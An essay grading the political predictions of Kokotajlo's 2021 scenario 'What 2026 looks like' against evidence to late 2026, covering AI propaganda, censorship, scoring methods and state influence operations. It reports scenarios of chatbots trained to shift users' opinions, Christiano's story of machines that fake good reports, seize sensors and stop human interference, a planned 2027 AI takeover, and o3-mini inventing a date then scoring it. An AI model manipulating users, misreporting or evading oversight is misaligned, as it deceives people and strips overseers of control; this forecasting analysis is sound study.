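# How 2021 scenarios of AI's political influence compare with what happened by 2026

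## The 2021 scenarios and what they said about politics

In 2021 a handful of researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) wrote stories about the years ahead. In these stories, states and campaigns use AI for propaganda, platforms use it for censorship, and chatbots nudge users toward views the chatbots' makers prefer. In one story, the people in charge depend on machines they no longer understand. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. It is a scenario forecast, a story of the future, with dates, that its author offers as a best guess, usually without probabilities. It runs from 2022 to 2026, so its last year is now ending.

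Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He joined OpenAI about a year later, left in 2024, and went on to found the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* (2025) is the sequel to the 2021 story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the sequel, said that Kokotajlo had got everything right the first time. He then made a few exceptions, including a predicted rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. Kokotajlo told the magazine *Asterisk* that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected, but that he had basically missed on propaganda (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). The story is therefore famous mostly for its technical chapters. Its politics deserves a separate look, especially because in some later scenarios AI gains influence over leaders themselves.

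The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to fit an existing model to a particular job. A chatbot is a model combined with content filters and an interface for conversation. A recommendation algorithm selects and ranks what each user of a site sees, usually by predicting what will hold that user's attention.

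The plot also depends on reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The score, or reward, can be anything the developer can measure, so a company can train a model to get clicks or, if it can measure its readers' opinions, to change those opinions.

### How Kokotajlo wrote it

The story began at an online workshop that Kokotajlo ran on 25 and 26 June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. His announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), asked participants to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, then revise and repeat. One of his sample objections was that the US government would surely do something at that point. AI Impacts collected the results, and its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) gave one purpose as checking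 that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. The group also noted that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios, so the collection shows which futures some people found worth writing down and is not a sample of what was likely.

Kokotajlo's own procedure was simple. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote the 2023 that seemed most plausible after it, and carried on in that way to 2026. Working forward was meant to keep him honest: most authors, he observed, know their ending and arrange events to reach it. In the notation of probability, the chance that the whole story comes true is

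P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022–23) × P(2025 | 2022–24) × P(2026 | 2022–25),

where the bar means "given". Even if each chapter had a one-in-two chance once the earlier ones had come true, the product would be about 3 percent. Each chapter also takes the previous ones as fact, so an early mistake can spoil a later year that Kokotajlo reasoned out perfectly well.

He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He had to invent a good deal to make it as detailed as he wanted, and in many places he kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He said that anyone who held the divergence against his judgment should produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable demand when judging how good a forecaster he was, but checking whether a particular political development happened doesn't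 require a rival story.

Kokotajlo posted the first five years of the story to get comments that would help him write 2027 and beyond, but he never finished the rest. In a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he disclosed that AI takes over in 2027 in the unfinished draft. He wanted this on the record because he suspected that readers who expected twenty or more quiet years had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. In the same comment he said he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda and was not sure why. Given the planned takeover, the political chapters describe a society one year before it loses control, though a reader who has only the published part can easily take the bad politics for the story's outcome.

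### The political plot

The chapters on 2022 and 2023 are mainly about technology and money. Chatbots are fun but shallow, hype builds, and investors fund apps that mostly do not work yet. The only political detail from these years, given in a later aside, is that the first major use of AI to move public opinion is a 2022 campaign to reduce vaccine hesitancy.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI enters politics in 2024, when various parties fine-tune large models to persuade. Russia and other states find that they can cheaply produce far more online propaganda with language models. AI also boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit through astroturfing, or faking grassroots support with accounts that pose as independent people. Kokotajlo first wrote that most Americans get their news from such sites, but added a correction after Grace pointed out that many Americans are over forty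 and still use television, radio and print.

In the story, publishers and campaigns go beyond A/B testing, which means showing two versions of a headline to different readers and keeping the one that does better. They fine-tune language models to write candidate titles and paragraphs. Some poll people at random to learn whether a piece of content pushes its audience toward a given opinion, instead of counting clicks or sales, and train the models on the results. Political campaigns do a lot of this before the story's presidential election, which Kamala Harris wins.

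Censorship grows at the same time. Neural networks scan posts and memes for hate speech, toxicity and a growing list of other things. Later, to prevent offences before they occur, the newsfeed algorithm is also rewarded for keeping low the probability that a user will write something censorable in the next 48 hours. In the 2010s, chatbots changed the subject or gave a canned reply when a conversation became controversial, which bored even the people who agreed with the reply. By the story's 2024, companies train chatbots to respond naturally and reward them partly for bringing users round to "better views".

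Outside the West, China and some other countries pursue the same technology more enthusiastically. The Chinese Communist Party, pleased with its progress in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong, brings forward its private estimate of when it can safely annex Taiwan. In America, a bipartisan movement worries about these trends, and Russia works to split it by setting those who fear censorship against those who fear Russian interference. Kokotajlo remarks that Russia's efforts are hardly necessary, since America is so polarised that much the same split would have happened anyway.

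In the main event of the 2025 chapter, AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. The chapter does not cover politics.

In the scenario, propaganda has improved faster than people expected by 2026. Various countries have passed rules against it, but the rules are inconsistent and often poorly enforced. Some cover Facebook but not the *New York Times*, and others cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or the reverse. Nearly every kind of online space, including email clients, suppresses some ideas and promotes others. People who remember 2021 think of it as a golden age.

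In Kokotajlo's scenario, the many small filter bubbles of earlier years merge into a few very large ones for economic reasons. The models that censor and persuade are expensive and hard to build, so small firms rent them from a company like Google and accept their slant. Groups that reject the slant have to build everything themselves. In his example, the Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" set of services with its own email, social network, payment processor and news aggregator, but it has few features, many bugs and propaganda techniques that are years out of date.

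As a result, the internet divides into territories, each with its own platforms, censorship and propaganda, and most users stay inside one. The story has four: one for the Western left, a less advanced one for the Western right, one under the Chinese Communist Party and one under Putin. Most people adopt the opinions their territory promotes without realizing it. Kokotajlo later told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies had seemed to him to be openly on the left and to be tilting public debate through their moderation decisions. For this part of the story, he extended that trend by five years, gave the companies better AI, and added a backlash from people who wanted a space of their own. Much of the plot therefore depended on the political mood of the technology industry in 2021.

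In the scenario, chatbots belong to the territories too. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them regularly, and sometimes ask for their political, ethical and religious opinions. When a chatbot offends a group, members of the group spread screenshots, and the company changes the training until the chatbot gives the approved answer. If two powerful groups want opposite answers, the company probably trains it to be evasive. Some technology executives also try to stop their chatbots from saying things that could encourage higher taxes or heavier regulation. Many of their employees resist, and sometimes succeed.

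In Kokotajlo's scenario, Western governments end up in gridlock because "the politicians are products of this memetic environment", meaning the mix of ideas that circulates around them. People in the scenario call it a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war.

No president, minister or civil servant relies on an AI advisor in any of the five chapters. The story's AI assistants in 2026 order toothpaste and look over cover letters. AI influences government indirectly in the story, by affecting the media and the public, and the results affect politicians as they do everyone else. A leader asking an AI what to do and following its advice would be a different kind of influence, and the story would contain no example of it even if every political detail proved correct.

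### Three companion texts

Much of the reasoning behind the plot had already appeared in Kokotajlo's essay *Persuasion Tools* (November 2020). *Persuasion Tools* lists six kinds of tool, three of which reappear in the story: analysers that test which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, and chatbots. The other three are a coach that tells its user how to persuade someone, drugs that make people more suggestible, and inputs that convert AI systems instead of people. Kokotajlo argued that better tools would make every ideology harder to dislodge and better at spreading, but that access would be unequal, and large movements would have the most money and data. He therefore expected fewer and stronger ideologies, which the story depicts as the internet territories of 2026.

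Kokotajlo sounds noticeably less alarmed in the essay than in the story, however. In the essay he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse. Even that worried him, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve the problems that advanced AI will bring. In the story's 2026, the tools improve surprisingly fast, and the only defence that gets much attention is the patchwork of weak rules.

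Paul Christiano, who had led work on language models at OpenAI, published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021. The story has no dates, and he did not offer it as his best guess. Compared with what he expected, alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people want) is somewhat harder, society copes more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

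In his story, machines take over running factories, investment and military procurement. Their work soon becomes too complicated to inspect, so people judge it by results and train the machines to ensure that no trouble is ever reported. Eventually the machines ensure good reports by seizing the sensors and stopping anyone who might interfere. Leaders in this story do depend on machine advice. Chief executives take their talking points from AI assistants, and commanders cannot understand their own automated army. Propaganda plays almost no part. The story has no starting year, so none of its events can be called late in 2026. It is useful as a picture of how leaders might depend on machines.

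*Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021) is a risk analysis with scenarios by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR. It draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes argued that persuasion is a natural and profitable use of AI, and an easy one to train for because feedback is quick and plentiful. She doubted that brief contact with an untrusted machine would change many minds. She was more concerned that people might spend months with an AI companion or assistant, which could then influence them as a friend or spouse does. She sketched pessimistic, central and optimistic scenarios for the world after five and ten years, and the first five years end this month.

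In the pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states spend billions on AI propaganda, bots pass for ordinary internet users, and 30 percent of young single people talk regularly to an AI companion, while marketers pay for these companions to recommend their brands. In the central scenario, states mostly keep chatbots away from controversial issues and rely on filtering what people see, and assistants learn that users reward good arguments for what they already believe. In the optimistic scenario, state propaganda is so clumsy that people laugh at it, and assistants are useful but plainly not very trustworthy. Barnes imagined people trusting assistants more than their friends on some questions only in the pessimistic ten-year scenario, and there she was describing the general public, not officials.

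Kokotajlo replied in the comments that she had focused on exotic possibilities, and that even her "moderately competent" persuaders went beyond what he expected within five years. He offered a more mundane scenario for 2026, with no exciting chatbots. In it, AI cuts the cost of censorship by a factor of a hundred, and content made with the latest tools shifts its audience's ideology twice as far, on average, as similar content did in 2020. He thought that world would be really dangerous too.

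## Turning a story into claims that can be scored

Readers who judge the politics of *What 2026 looks like* by general impression can defend almost any verdict. Kokotajlo thinks he basically missed on propaganda, but a reader of his interview with Collier told him he had been right. The reader could only reach that verdict by counting chatbots that flatter their users, and other systems with no partisan aim, as propaganda, so the two were grading different statements. A score is meaningful only if the grader decides what each statement claims before checking what happened.

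### From statements to claims

The grader first copies out every statement in the text that could turn out to be false. Even this step takes judgement. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage asked the language model GPT-4o to list the predictions in a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. Human readers had found 14. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, depending on the run, although Spicer had chosen settings meant to make its output repeatable.

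Many sentences contain several claims, so the grader splits them until each part could come true without the others. A topic that yields many parts then counts for more in a plain average. For example, 7 of the 15 numerical predictions graded in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) were about computing power. A plain average over the predictions put actual progress at 75 percent of the forecast pace. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58 and 66 percent.

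Each claim then needs a test that specifies who must do what, how much, and by what date. Even with careful wording, some cases are hard to score. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not prompted. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself MechaHitler. Users had prompted some of this behaviour but not all of it, and the AI Futures Project could not say how far the incident counted.

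The cut-off date for evidence is 5 December 2026, so the story's last chapter gets slightly less than its full year.

Each claim then gets a difficulty rating, for how surprising it was in August 2021, and a label. The label says whether the claim is about capability (what AI can do), deployment (who uses it for what) or effect (what that use changes in people or politics). This keeps evidence for one kind of claim from being counted as evidence for another. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds supports a capability claim, but it doesn't show that any campaign used such a chatbot, and a campaign's use of one doesn't show that it won any votes.

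The grader looks for evidence only after writing the tests. Anyone writing tests in late 2026 already knows a good deal about how things turned out, and no procedure can undo that. But this order at least stops the grader from moving a threshold after seeing whether the evidence meets it.

### Why a Brier score does not work here

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) gives the Brier score as an example. For N yes-or-no forecasts, the score is

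B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) suit this formula. In each of five categories, its author named a task that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a chance of about 20 percent. An 80 percent forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails.

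Kokotajlo's story states no probabilities, so its Brier score depends on how confident the grader assumes he was. Spicer later scored the story, as the next part describes, and judged 19 statements right and 7 wrong. If the grader treats every statement as certain, the Brier score on those 26 is 7/26, or about 0.27. Someone who said "50 percent" to everything would get 0.25, which is better. If the grader assumes Kokotajlo was 70 percent sure of each statement, the score is 0.20, which is better still.

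Spicer called the Brier score inappropriate for predictions of this kind, though he thought that subjective ratings could still be informative.

### The Arb scale and Spicer's scores

Spicer's ratings come from a study of science fiction writers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research group Arb to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether thoughtful people who try to predict the distant future do better than guesswork. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that the three were neither great nor terrible at prediction.

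Arb rated each prediction twice. For correctness, a prediction got 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The difficulty scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning when the prediction was made |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | The consensus among experts |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | Ahead of the trend, or strangely detailed |
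| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

As Karnofsky explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Arb did not try to record how confident the writers had been. Karnofsky cared more about whether they made non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true. Arb also excluded the writers' fiction. The scale was therefore made for statements that authors presented as predictions. It fits a story less well, since Kokotajlo included some details only because he needed something to happen next.

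Difficulty is the less reliable of the two ratings because graders have to recall how the future looked beforehand, and people recall that differently. After Karnofsky had drafted his article, the difficulty rating of one of Clarke's predictions dropped to a 3. Karnofsky disagreed because he found that prediction more impressive than any that still had a 4.

In February 2025 Spicer applied both ratings to the story's chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024. His *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) took about an hour of scoring, mostly by intuition, with a quick search where he was particularly unsure. He changed several scores after the forecaster Eli Lifland commented on a draft. These are his counts by chapter, with the mean correctness that follows from them:

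| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Mean (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row differs from Spicer's published version, which counts 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong. His figures add up to 33, although he also gives the total as 35. He may have forgotten to update the row after adding two predictions, because he writes elsewhere in the evaluation that he had recorded 33 himself and that a language model found two more he had missed.

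His published mean is also higher than his own table supports. The counts give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35 = 47/35, or about 1.34, but he reports 1.43, which would require 50 points. He revised his spreadsheet at least once after publication, so the mean and the table may come from different versions. The correction is small and doesn't change his main finding that more than half of the statements were fully right.

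Accuracy falls from chapter to chapter, as Spicer expected. Five of the seven wrong statements are in the 2024 chapter, where AI also enters politics, but they are not necessarily political. The two that seemed worst to him were about hype fading and new chip factories ending a shortage. He skimmed the list and had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, though he did not count them separately. This matters for the political claims because nearly all of them are about AI's use or effects.

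Scores based on an hour of intuition are also open to dispute. One reader thought the statement about fading hype was completely right. Another questioned Spicer's evidence for a statement he had found especially impressive, that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Spicer had cited a model that used less than a tenth of that. The reader suggested Grok-2, which used 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer agreed that this was much better evidence.

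Spicer also multiplied correctness by difficulty, a measure he calls smartness, and got an average of 3.37. Asimov's averages in the Arb study were 2.50 for smartness and 0.82 for correctness, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair. It is safer to keep the two ratings separate, because a vague claim with no trend behind it can be rated ambiguous and still score 1 × 5 = 5, more than the 2 × 2 = 4 for a clear and correct statement of expert consensus.

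### What went wrong when a model tried it

Spicer then gave the job to o3-mini, an OpenAI model released in early 2025. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so he compared its work with his own only for the chapters on 2022 and 2023. He gave it the text in short pieces and asked it twice to find predictions, the second time including the ones it had already found.

It listed 29 predictions, and Spicer accepted 23 of them. The list included the political aside about the 2022 vaccine campaign, which Spicer had overlooked because it appears in the 2024 chapter.

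The model also merged separate predictions, skipped some passages and made up dates. It turned the Chinese leaders' private estimate about Taiwan, from the 2024 chapter, into a prediction for 2030. When Spicer asked it to score a prediction with that date, it did so and gave a plausible reason.

The model's scores were further from Spicer's than its list was. On average, they differed by 0.75 on correctness (out of a possible 2) and by 0.83 on difficulty (out of a possible 4). The model had no web search, and Spicer thought most of the disagreements came from facts it could have looked up. Newer models are more useful for this work. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* used two of them, Fable and Sol, for much of the scoring. However, better search does not settle how to divide a sentence into claims or what "a lot" means.

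### Hits, misses and late arrivals

The scores for the political claims follow Arb's correctness scale, with 2 for a hit, 1 for a partial hit and 0 for a miss. A claim is a partial hit if it meets only part of its test, or if there is good evidence both for and against it.

Some claims are unscoreable because public evidence cannot settle them. The grader gives them no number and counts them separately. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded a group of well-known futurists, similarly declined to give John Naisbitt a percentage because Naisbitt's predictions were too vague.

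Whether an unsupported claim is a miss or unscoreable depends on what would be visible if it were true. A new law or a public product leaves traces, so a claim that predicted one is a miss if nobody can find them. But a company could change a chatbot's training in private. Kokotajlo told Collier that a company wanting to tilt its users' politics would do it in a way outsiders could not see. He doubts that any company is doing so, partly because no whistleblower has come forward. The lack of a whistleblower is a sensible reason for doubt, but it is too weak to score the claim as a miss.

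Nine of the claims below are about 2024, but the evidence runs for nearly two years more, so the scoring needs a rule for predictions that came true late. Graders have handled lateness in different ways. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy on 147 predictions, counting 12 that were off by a year or two as "essentially correct". Without those 12, the figure would be 78 percent. Luu checked the same list and got 7 percent, so leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap, and most of it must come from different standards for calling a prediction true. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* gave a C-minus to a prediction that took a few years longer than expected. The AI Futures Project estimates how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. This works for quantities such as revenue or test scores, but few of the political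 claims have a number to track.

A claim about 2024 that first came true in 2025 or 2026 scores 1, even if it came true completely. It gets only partial credit because the dates are much of what made the story unusual, but a forecast that was a year early should still score higher than one about something that never happened. For claims about campaigns, the deadline is the presidential election of 5 November 2024, so a practice that first appeared in the 2026 midterm elections is late.

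A prediction can also be wrong because the event happens too early. Astral Codex Ten listed American limits on chip exports to China among the story's errors because they came in late 2022, not mid-2024. Nearly all the political claims describe a state of affairs rather than a single event, so an early start doesn't count against them if the description still holds in the stated year.

### Two sentences taken apart

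Kokotajlo follows his account of models trained on opinion polls with this sentence: "Political campaigns do this a lot in the lead-up to Harris' election." Graded whole, the sentence is false, because Donald Trump won. That would be a poor reason to conclude anything about AI, so the sentence needs splitting into four parts:

- Campaigns use AI to write and test persuasive content.
- Some of them train their models on measured changes of opinion, and not on clicks or donations.
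- This kind of training is common.
- Kamala Harris wins the election.

A campaign that asks a chatbot to draft fundraising emails meets the first part but not the second. Checking the second would require a record of what the model was trained on, which campaigns and their suppliers have little reason to publish. Scoring the third requires a number in place of "a lot", which could reasonably mean both main presidential campaigns or at least ten campaigns for Congress. If no campaign trained a model this way, the second and third parts both fail, so one fact counts as two misses. The fourth part is a clear miss, but it isn't in the table because it is a forecast about an election, not AI. Including it would add one miss.

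In the other sentence, set in 2024, AI-enabled astroturfing boosts "much of the politically-relevant content" on sites such as Twitter and Reddit. "Much" is less than "most", so a threshold below half seems fair, and a quarter is generous to the story. It is better to measure that share by views than by number of posts, because thousands of posts that nobody reads would inflate a count of posts. "Boosted" also covers more than "written", so a real person's post counts if fake accounts push it up the page and AI helps to run those accounts.

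That gives a clear test, but someone needs the data to carry it out. Outside researchers can count only the fake accounts that they or the platforms have caught. This count is a minimum, and it may be low because the better accounts escaped detection. Kokotajlo told Collier that the people who would know are those who run the bot farms, and they don't publish papers. Collier added that the platforms probably have data too, but that Twitter isn't sharing any. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or so small that it hardly matters. Unless a platform opens its records, the claim probably can't be scored.

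### The political claims

All twenty claims come from *What 2026 looks like*. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* has no dates, so none come from it. The table omits the Taiwan estimate because it is a private judgement by Chinese leaders and isn't about AI. *What 2026 looks like* contains no claim about officials who rely on AI advice, so evidence on that question can't affect its score.

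Where the story gives an example of a general claim, the test applies to the general claim. In a comment on Spicer's evaluation, Kokotajlo conceded that nothing like his Mormon-built internet had appeared, but wondered whether Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Trump's creation of Truth Social meant that things were roughly on track anyway. Claim 18 can be met without Mormons, but a single social network is not enough to meet it.

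The difficulty ratings are judgements of how hard each claim was to predict in August 2021. Claim 1 gets only a 2, for instance, because the story already cites a report on the use of language models for propaganda. Each test describes what would count as a correct prediction.

| No. | Claim | Year | Type | Difficulty | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia and other states use language models to write online propaganda | 2024 | Deployment | 2 | Platforms, AI companies or governments document covert operations of this kind by Russia and at least one other state |
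| 2 | Language models let these states cheaply produce far more propaganda | 2024 | Deployment | 3 | At least one state operation doubles its output after adopting a language model, without a similar rise in staff or spending |
| 3 | AI astroturfing boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit | 2024 | Deployment | 4 | On both sites, posts boosted by fake accounts that AI helps to run get at least a quarter of all views of political posts |
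| 4 | Campaigns use AI to write and test persuasive content | 2024 | Deployment | 3 | A campaign or supplier confirms doing both in a US federal race before the election |
| 5 | Some campaigns train models on measured changes of opinion | 2024 | Deployment | 4 | A campaign or supplier documents such training, based on polls or experiments, before the election |
| 6 | Campaigns do this a lot | 2024 | Deployment | 4 | Both main presidential campaigns, or at least ten campaigns for Congress, do what claim 5 describes |
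| 7 | AI propaganda keeps getting more powerful | 2026 | Capability | 3 | In controlled experiments, models from 2025 or 2026 change political opinions more than earlier models do |
| 8 | Countries regulate AI propaganda, but the rules are a patchwork | 2026 | Effect | 2 | At least three countries have binding rules on AI-made political content, and the rules differ in whom or what they cover |
| 9 | Conformism, censorship and polarisation are noticeably worse than in 2021 | 2026 | Effect | 3 | Repeated US measures show a clear rise in at least two of these: people hiding their opinions, posts removed by large platforms, hostility between parties |
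| 10 | Most people adopt the opinions that their part of the internet promotes | 2026 | Effect | 4 | A study of representative users finds that most of them move toward the views their main platforms promote |
| 11 | Companies reward chatbots for bringing users round to "better views" | 2024 | Deployment | 4 | Documents, or staff with direct knowledge, show that a widely used chatbot's training rewarded changes in users' opinions on controversial topics |
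| 12 | Chatbots can discuss politics consistently and at length | 2026 | Capability | 3 | In published tests, leading chatbots keep the same position on most political questions when the wording changes and the conversation is long |
| 13 | Companies adjust chatbots whose political answers cause offence | 2026 | Deployment | 2 | At least two large companies change a chatbot's political answers after public complaints |
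| 14 | Chatbots from rival territories give different political answers | 2026 | Deployment | 3 | On the same questions, chatbots from China, Russia and the Western right lean toward their own side's views, compared with mainstream Western chatbots |
| 15 | Some technology executives try to stop chatbots from encouraging higher taxes or heavier regulation | 2026 | Deployment | 4 | Documents, or staff with direct knowledge, show at least two chief executives doing so |
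| 16 | Neural networks scan posts and memes for a growing list of offences | 2024 | Deployment | 1 | At least two large platforms do this and add to the list between 2021 and 2024 |
| 17 | Newsfeeds steer users away from writing things that the platform would censor | 2024 | Deployment | 4 | A large platform's feed algorithm gets a reward for making such posts less likely, over any period of time |
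| 18 | A religious or conservative group builds its own set of internet services | 2026 | Deployment | 4 | One group or alliance runs at least three of these: email, a social network, payments, a news aggregator |
| 19 | Most people keep mostly to one internet territory | 2026 | Effect | 4 | Usage data show that most Americans spend most of their time for news and social media on services tied to one political side |
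| 20 | Western governments are gridlocked because the online environment shapes their politicians | 2026 | Effect | 3 | Legislatures in the US and at least two other Western countries pass fewer major laws than in 2021, and research traces part of the fall to that environment |

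## Whether AI propaganda grew as predicted

Kokotajlo had a recent source for his forecast about propaganda. In May 2021, three months before he posted the story, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, known as CSET, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. Its researchers had free access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was not yet open to the public. They tested whether it could write material for disinformation campaigns, which spread false or misleading claims on purpose. They gave it six tasks that are common in such campaigns:

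| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article retold from a new point of view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy theories in the manner of QAnon | A close match in style, but with unknown appeal to followers |
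| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a particular race, religion or other group | Credible within minutes when a person helped, but full of stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change views on foreign policy | Some survey respondents changed their positions after reading messages that people had selected |

GPT-3 did best when a skilled person wrote its instructions and edited its output. It tended to lose focus and to adopt extreme views, though CSET thought these faults mattered less in disinformation than in other writing. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that CSET's researchers did not think any existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the online interference in the 2016 US election. But they expected a model like GPT-3 to help people write passable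 messages on a much larger scale.

All six tests measured capability. CSET thought its results underestimated what a state with more money and fewer scruples could achieve, but said it was hard to know whether states would try. Kokotajlo assumed that they would, and that the resulting propaganda would soon fill American social media.

CSET also advised defenders to focus on the fake accounts that spread messages, because GPT-3's text was so hard to distinguish from human writing. The advice is sensible, but following it makes the forecast harder to check, because a platform that finds an operation through its accounts can remove it without learning whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

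### Operations, content, readers and opinions

People arguing about AI propaganda often confuse four quantities: how many operations investigators have detected, how much content those operations produced, how many people saw it, and how many changed their minds. Knowing that one of these is large is little help in estimating the others.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories under their names (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

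These figures cover one detected operation and almost 100 articles. They don't measure how many people read or believed the stories. Seven fake reporters with real bylines could have more influence than a million posts that nobody sees, or they could have none.

Claim 1, about states, can be checked using documented operations alone, but checking claim 2, about astroturfing, requires a measure of how much those operations produced. Claim 3 is much harder to check because it is about what people saw.

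### What states did with language models

Claim 1 came true within its predicted year. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were already experimenting with AI before the 2024 election. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert operations in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and an Israeli company ran the fifth. They used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate them and fix their grammar. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five.

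The best evidence for claim 2 comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Morgan Wack, Linvill and two colleagues compared the site before and after the change. They found that the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

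This is close to what Kokotajlo predicted, but he also said that states would do it cheaply. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people worked on DCWeekly or what it cost, so its staff may have grown along with its output. It seems more likely that the extra output came from the language model, which can easily rewrite other outlets' articles, but the low cost is still an inference.

A forecast of "lots more" propaganda is also easy to meet if all of it counts equally, whether or not anyone reads it. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The network automatically copies and translates much of this material from Russian state media and Telegram channels, and its sites have few human visitors.

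In the pessimistic five-year scenario of Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, authoritarian states invest about $100 million a year in basic research on AI propaganda and spend billions on producing and distributing it. She compared this with the Internet Research Agency, which reportedly spent $1.25 million a month during the 2016 election. That is $15 million a year, so even $1 billion would be more than 60 times as much. She guessed that in 2021 the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on propaganda of all kinds, but had seen no estimate she trusted.

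No public budget shows whether any state has reached Barnes's figures. Even a published budget might not reveal much about the amount of propaganda, because language models make it cheaper to write. Barnes cited an estimate that Chinese party workers wrote about 500 million social media posts to improve the party's image, and thought this work was well suited to automation. If China automated it, the number of posts could rise while spending fell. Evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction of cheap propaganda could therefore count against Barnes's prediction of spending in the billions, and vice versa.

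There is some evidence of Chinese investment in AI propaganda. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University disclosed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had developed an AI system for propaganda. The documents described operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed the account. The documents are better evidence of the company's aims than of its results.

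### Bots that pass for people

In the same scenario, Barnes imagined that by now it would be very hard to tell bots from ordinary internet users. A state could then fake a majority opinion, and the main defence would be to assume that anyone you hadn't met in person might not be real. In her optimistic scenario, people learn which questions expose a bot, and states keep retraining the bots to answer them.

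She was right about AI's ability to imitate people. She noted in 2021 that OpenAI's own researchers already had trouble telling short GPT-3 news articles from human ones. The Iranian operation shows that invented people can now get past editors whose job includes checking who they are dealing with.

Chatbots don't help much in detecting AI-made fakes, either. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created it.

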